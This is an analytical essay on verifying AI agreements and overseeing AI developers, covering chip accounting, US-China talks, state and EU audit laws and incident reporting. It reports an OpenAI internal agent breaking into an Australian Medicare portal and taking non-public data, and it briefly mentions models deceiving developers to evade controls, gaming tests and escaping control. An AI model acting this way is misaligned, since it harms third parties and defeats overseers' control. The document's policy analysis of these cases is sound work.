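The paper illustrates these effects with historical examples. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the true gap might have prevented some of the build-up. Public information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, because it showed the Americans that they were in a close race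 and they hurried to catch up. But the paper gives only one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the examples illustrate the model without testing it.

Both models at first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, countries become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. If neither country knows its own capability, both contribute equally to overall safety, and enmity is 0.9, the safety level falls by 45%. This version seems closer to AI, since a developer can cause an accident during testing without taking the lead.

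These results are a reason to be careful about publishing progress, but not a reason to reject verification. Countries in both models can choose any safety level. If they had agreed on a minimum and could check it, learning that a rival was close would tempt them less to cut safety. An inspector who reported only whether each side was keeping the agreement would also reveal less about who was ahead.

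### Ways to check limits on AI

Proposals to verify AI agreements usually start with chips, because developers need thousands of specialised ones to train the most capable models. *Chip accounting* means knowing how many of these chips exist and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier, so that inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and check that they are the right ones.

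Inspectors can then compare the electricity the data centre uses with the amount its declared chips should need. If it declares 100,000 chips that use a kilowatt each but draws 110 megawatts instead of 100, it may have 10,000 undeclared chips.

This works much less well if the missing chips are somewhere else. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would use only a megawatt per site, about as much as an ordinary factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites with satellites, infrared images, news reports and inspections, but warns that developers are getting better at splitting training between many small sites. It considers two methods more robust to such splitting: records that track each chip between owners, and programmes that encourage employees to report violations.

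Chip accounting can show that declared sites contain what their owners claim. It also reveals how much computing power a rival has and where to attack it, though satellites already show some of this for large data centres. Chips sold before the records began are hard to account for later. A limit on chips also constrains developers less over time if they learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

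*Inspection of data centres* would go further by checking what the chips are doing. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks of this kind at declared sites to prevent large-scale training. One proposal would restrict how precise the chips' calculations can be, to help inspectors tell AI work from other computing.

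An inspector who can see what a data centre is doing may also see its customers' data, its military work and the model. A stolen model would be far more useful to a rival than a glimpse of a missile factory, because the rival could copy and run it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it should be easy to show that a data centre can prevent chip theft, but harder to show that it can protect a model.

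When inspectors can't be sure of compliance, the draft treaty requires the chips to be switched off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. This proves compliance and reveals very little, but it prevents the chips from doing anything useful. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the great powers between the wars, which could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning civilian motor vehicles as well. The treaty's less restrictive option, monitoring chips while they run, depends on better methods that its technical body has yet to develop.

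*Confidential computation* is meant to remove the trade-off by having a computer check secret data and reveal only the result. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one approach in 2023. A developer saves records throughout a training run and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if the developer changed the record. Inspectors later choose some stretches of the run at random. A secure computer repeats them and reports whether they match the records and follow the rules.

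The inspectors can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. If 20 out of 1,000 stretches broke the rules, checking 100 at random would catch at least one of them about 88% of the time. In the earlier example, that would be enough to deter cheating, and the inspecting country would learn almost nothing it could exploit.

Confidential computation checks only the runs that a developer has recorded. A developer could do the forbidden training on undeclared chips, so the method still depends on chip accounting. Both countries also have to trust the hardware, as with the secure chips that Schlegel and Sun propose for negotiations, and each would have good reason to suspect a machine that the other had designed.

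Large data centres are more like battleships, which rivals could count from outside, while the work inside them is more like aircraft production. An agreement not to build data centres above a certain size therefore looks much easier to verify than one that allows them but forbids certain kinds of training.

### Voluntary pauses by AI developers

AI companies can also promise to slow down without a treaty. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

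The new condition resembles the leading team's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. An unconditional pledge puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals are close, so they have reason to doubt that it would keep the pledge then. A conditional pledge is easier to believe. But if two companies at the same level both adopt it, neither will pause, although that is when the model predicts the most danger. Rivals would also struggle to check the condition, because a company's lead depends partly on its unreleased models.

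The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could act as the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman recommend. They would see a company's secrets but tell its rivals only whether it was keeping an agreed limit. This works only if every company trusts them to report violations and keep everything else secret. Embedding evaluators also can't stop a race until the companies or their governments agree on a limit for them to check.

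### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. Neither statement limits what either country can build.

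A channel for reporting AI incidents needs much less verification than a limit on AI. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and attacks a foreign hospital's computers, both governments gain if the victim quickly learns that the attack was an accident. Even so, the policy analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

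A government may be tempted to keep quiet about an accident because a report would show what its AI systems can do. It could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Triolo thought the reporting channel could be useful even when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the dialogue wider aims before he met his Chinese counterparts in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that these included sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping decisions under human judgement. Shared testing methods could help both countries avoid accidents without revealing much about who is ahead, if they exchange the methods and not the results.

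After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), described Xi's position more generally, as a call to work together to keep AI under human control. By late November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

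This pledge would be unusually hard to verify. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not whether a person ordered it. Inspectors would have to examine military command systems, which both countries would be very reluctant to show a rival. Even then, they might find an officer who approves whatever the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines this way under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

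The pledge may still hold without verification if both governments want to keep control of their own weapons. In that case, cheating would bring little benefit, so little inspection would be needed. The danger of cheating would grow if AI made decisions so much faster than people that a country with a human in charge expected to lose.

Rivals might also trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain doesn't need a court to enforce it, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries.

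American policy has so far relied more on denying China technology than on offering it in exchange for limits. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These controls may slow China down without its consent, but they also give it another reason to make its own chips. According to The Straits Times, Bessent thought China was trying to do so but was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, American sales records will cover a smaller share of the world's AI chips, and any later treaty that relies on counting chips will depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

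## Can governments and auditors oversee AI developers who know more than they do?

A treaty on AI would bind governments, which would each have to make their own companies comply. A government can fine companies on its territory, search their offices and ban their products, powers it lacks over a foreign rival. But it has to know when to use them, and AI developers know much more about their systems than any regulator does.

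A developer chooses which tests to run on a new model and sees what the model can do long before outsiders can use it. It is often the first to learn of an accident. It also knows how much work its staff put into safety, while outsiders mainly see the documents it publishes.

The developer also knows more about what precautions cost. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would delay each new model for two months of testing. The tests would remove a 1.2% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, so they are worth $120 million on average. The delay costs the developer either $50 million or $200 million, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which.

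A regulator that knew the cost would require the tests only when they were cheap, for an average gain of $35 million. A regulator that doesn't know the cost would lose $5 million on average by always requiring them, so it does better not to require them at all. A developer with low costs therefore has good reason to claim they are high, like the water company that overcharged the town.

### The Medicare portal breach

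In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

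| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
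| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs, then took at least 29 days to tell the government. It sent the notice to a general email address (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay. He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

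OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the responsible minister used very similar words and rated the impact as low. The agency's staff were still going through their logs to check whether the agent had done anything OpenAI had not described.

Officials had their own reasons to control the news. One adviser worried that OpenAI might announce the breach, and the agency's security chief said he would ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

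OpenAI looked for incidents, found this breach and reported it. The documents don't show that it tried to hide the breach, but the government learned of it only when OpenAI decided to disclose it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

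OpenAI also promised a task force with independent Australian experts to improve how it notifies governments, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. It offered to support the country's cyber defences. This help may be valuable, but it could also make the government more dependent on a company it has to oversee.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

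In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California set its rules in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its strictest rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor must check whether the developer has complied every year.

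The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the audit rules don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor who finds fault. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from a client and expects to keep that client for five years if it is satisfied. A critical report in the first year could cost the auditor $4 million in later profits, even though the fee for that report stays the same. The Gujarat experiment reduced this pressure by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and repeating tests, but Illinois requires none of these measures.

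The auditor is allowed to see everything reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking. The developer then publishes the audit report with sensitive details removed, and sends the state the same redacted version. The state can ask for more access, but the developer may still redact. As with arms inspections, there are good reasons for this secrecy, but it may leave officials unable to judge what the auditor missed.

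A critical audit brings no automatic penalty. Only the Illinois attorney general can take a developer to court, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Another weakness, which higher fines would not fix, is that the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own plan. The law lists subjects that the plan must cover but largely leaves the standards to the developer. This is reasonable to the extent that developers know best which precautions are worth taking, but it also means that a developer that promises little can pass easily.

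California has prepared for AI audits but doesn't require developers to hire auditors. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed two laws on the subject. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also decide how to suspend organisations that have conflicts of interest or issue misleading reports.

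The second law covers people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029, they must join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work, and individual auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have also stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Auditors must give the company a report that lists anything within the audit's scope that they could not examine. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration.

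Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Building up a supply of qualified auditors before requiring audits may be sensible, since a sudden requirement could leave developers choosing among a few firms with little experience.

### European powers and American promises

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission more direct power. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, request access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

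Under these powers, the developer neither chooses nor pays the examiner. The Commission still needs enough experts and has to decide which models to examine. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may be less useful against risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

The American government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

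Under the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, each company promises to monitor its models and have an internal team check the monitoring. Each also promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method.

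Trump said the companies understand "that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Under the accord, a committee of the company's board is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problem an auditor finds. But the committee serves the company's shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late, and the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores the auditor's warning. The accord does state that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

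### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An annual auditor might learn of an incident months later, but an evaluator with access to OpenAI's security records could have known about the Medicare breach by 12 August. That could have helped Australia only if the evaluator was free to tell someone outside the company.

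Working side by side with a developer can also make an evaluator less critical. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. In 2009, Beim reported that the New York Fed's staff were often too deferential to the banks. An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI developer later might feel similar pressure to defer.

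The table compares who would oversee developers under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | What the overseer may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A redacted public report, and possibly a court case and a fine |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | The assessed company may pay | Whatever the company agrees to show | No penalty under this law, but courts may consider the audit |
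| California AB 1405 | Usually the audited company, from the state register | Usually the audited company | The law gives no new right of access | A report to the company, with no fine for the company under this law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | Documents, the model and source code | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and large fines |
| White House accord | Developer | The accord does not say | The accord sets no minimum | The board committee is supposed to ensure a remedy |
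| Embedded evaluators | Developer, under a voluntary pledge | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on what the evaluator may report |

### Licensed private regulators

If governments lack expertise and companies can't be trusted to check themselves, a third option is to create a market for regulation. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed.

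Private regulators could pay enough to attract experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. But they might compete for developers by being lenient. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $20 million by relaxing its standards, and would lose $80 million in future profits if the government withdrew its licence. If there is a 20% chance that the government notices, the expected loss is only $16 million, so the regulator would gain by being lenient. The government would need at least a 25% chance of noticing to deter the regulator.

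Hadfield and Clark want the government to prevent this by monitoring results. That could work for frequent problems, such as wrong advice from a medical chatbot, but it is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 under a strict regulator and 1 in 100 under a lenient one. After ten years, the lenient regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the strict one. To tell the two apart, the government would have to examine their methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped the regulators would supply.

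How the government pays private regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warned against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. In their model, developers would adjust to how hard regulators were looking, which would discourage regulators from improving their methods. They recommended paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This again requires someone to repeat some of the checks.

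California considered a related scheme. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have been immune from civil claims over harm those models caused. This immunity would have made lenient certifiers even more attractive to developers, but the enacted law doesn't include it.

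### Have AI companies captured AI policy?

Stigler would have expected AI companies to shape these rules in their own favour. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Companies' ability to set the agenda came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The interviews show how the experts thought capture might happen, but not how often it changed a law. They took place before the laws described here.

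Political spending has grown since then. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Campaign groups have raised far more. Leading the Future, which wants national rules in place of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums show that the companies and their investors care a lot about policy, but they don't all want the same policy, and spending doesn't guarantee results.

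A company's support for a law is also weak evidence of capture. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and had only five opponents in the Senate. A sceptic could say the companies liked it because they could choose their own auditors. Large companies can also afford an audit more easily than small ones, but the audits apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, and an industry that wanted to keep out newcomers would have preferred a lower threshold.

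The companies may have backed the bill to prevent accidents, which could damage the whole industry. A developer that already pays for precautions also gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them. That motive is selfish, but the rule can still benefit the public. Or the companies may want certainty about what the law requires. The Illinois law lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, so they don't have to follow two sets of rules.

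Illinois governor JB Pritzker blamed special interests for the lack of a federal law, saying that "many are captive" to those who profit from having no regulation, according to Capitol News Illinois. He may be right, but some politicians may sincerely think that rules would do more harm than good.

Changes to a bill can be more revealing, especially if records show who asked for them. SB 813 lost its immunity for developers. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety, but the final law lacks that too. Since the first change removed a benefit to developers and the second removed a possible constraint on them, the two together aren't clear evidence that industry captured the process.

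### Making developers pay for harm

Courts can sometimes give developers better incentives than regulators can, because courts don't need to know in advance what precautions cost. In the testing example, a developer that had to pay for any accident would run the tests if they cost $50 million and skip them if they cost $200 million, which is what a fully informed regulator would have chosen.

This assumes that the developer could pay $10 billion. If it had only $2 billion, the tests would save it just $24 million on average, and it would skip them even at the lower cost. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but the insurer would need to know how careful the developer was, and would have the same trouble finding out as a regulator.

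Victims also need evidence, much of which only the developer has. A revised European law on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. In the United States, the Illinois Senate passed a version of SB 315 that gives injured people no new right to sue. California's SB 813 says a court may consider an audit but should not treat it as conclusive.

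Liability works badly for warning signs that cause little harm. If nobody lost money or was injured because of the Medicare breach, there would be little to claim in court, even if the same weakness in OpenAI's controls could later have led to something much worse.

### Reporting incidents

Reporting rules can catch warnings like this if lawmakers define incidents broadly enough. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". In the Medicare case, that deadline would have expired by 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI told the government. But the breach probably would not have counted, because the definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the breach had counted, the report would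 have gone to Illinois officials, who would not have had to pass it on to Australia.

The deadline also starts only when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which gives it a reason not to look too hard. Suppose an incident costs a developer $10 million if it reports the problem itself and $30 million if an outsider finds it first. If outsiders find only 20% of incidents, a developer that never looks loses an average of $6 million per incident. Looking and reporting costs less than this only if outsiders would find more than a third of incidents.

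A government can encourage companies to report incidents by treating those that come forward more leniently, or by getting better at finding incidents itself. Illinois keeps incident reports out of public records, which gives developers less reason to withhold them but makes it harder for the public to see whether officials act on them. The state also requires developers to describe how they identify incidents, but largely lets them decide how thorough to be. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

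Employees can reveal what their company doesn't report. The Senate's version of SB 315 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A law against retaliation also cannot easily help whistleblowers who want to move to another AI company if that company quietly prefers not to hire them.

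### Public testing

Government scientists who test AI models don't have to win the developer's business. They can check what companies and private auditors tell officials, and develop tests that apply to every developer. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government for this reason.

Expertise helps only if officials use it. Australia launched its AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but Services Australia had not contacted it by 19 September. Information Age reports that a minister's representative suggested that afternoon telling the institute about the breach the following Monday, because "we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted Services Australia soon afterwards.

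Public testers also need access. If a developer gives them only the version it plans to sell, they learn little about an internal system that lacks the usual safeguards. If access is voluntary, the developer can delay it or attach conditions, and testers who want to be invited back may be reluctant to criticise. A legal right of access solves that problem but not the shortage of specialists, whom AI companies can often pay much more than public bodies can.

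### Would AI tools help the auditor or the developer?

No team of people could read billions of agent runs, so AI tools could make audits much more thorough. How much they help an auditor depends on how many of the records the auditor can access. Suppose a developer runs a monitoring tool on all its records and the tool catches 95% of breaches. An auditor with the same tool but only a random tenth of the records would have a 9.5% chance of catching a given breach. An auditor with access to all the records would do far better, even with a tool that catches only 60% of breaches.

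A sample of records, like random checks of a training run, is more useful when a problem happens often. If there were 30 similar breaches, an auditor who saw a tenth of the records would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Someone also has to investigate the runs that a monitoring tool flags. If the tool wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless runs, a billion such runs will produce 10,000 false alarms. The developer's engineers know what each system was supposed to do and can dismiss most of these quickly. An outsider may have to ask the engineers for an explanation, and would then be relying on the developer's word again.

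Developers can use AI against oversight too. They can produce long safety reports with little effort, or train models to do well on tests they have seen before. They usually have the best models first, while an auditor may have to rent an older one from the company it audits. The auditor could avoid this dependence by using a competitor's model, but developers would be reluctant to let a rival's system read their records. A government could run an auditing model on its own secure computers, outside the control of the developer and its rivals. The government would still need the legal right to see the developer's original records, and staff who could tell when the model was wrong.
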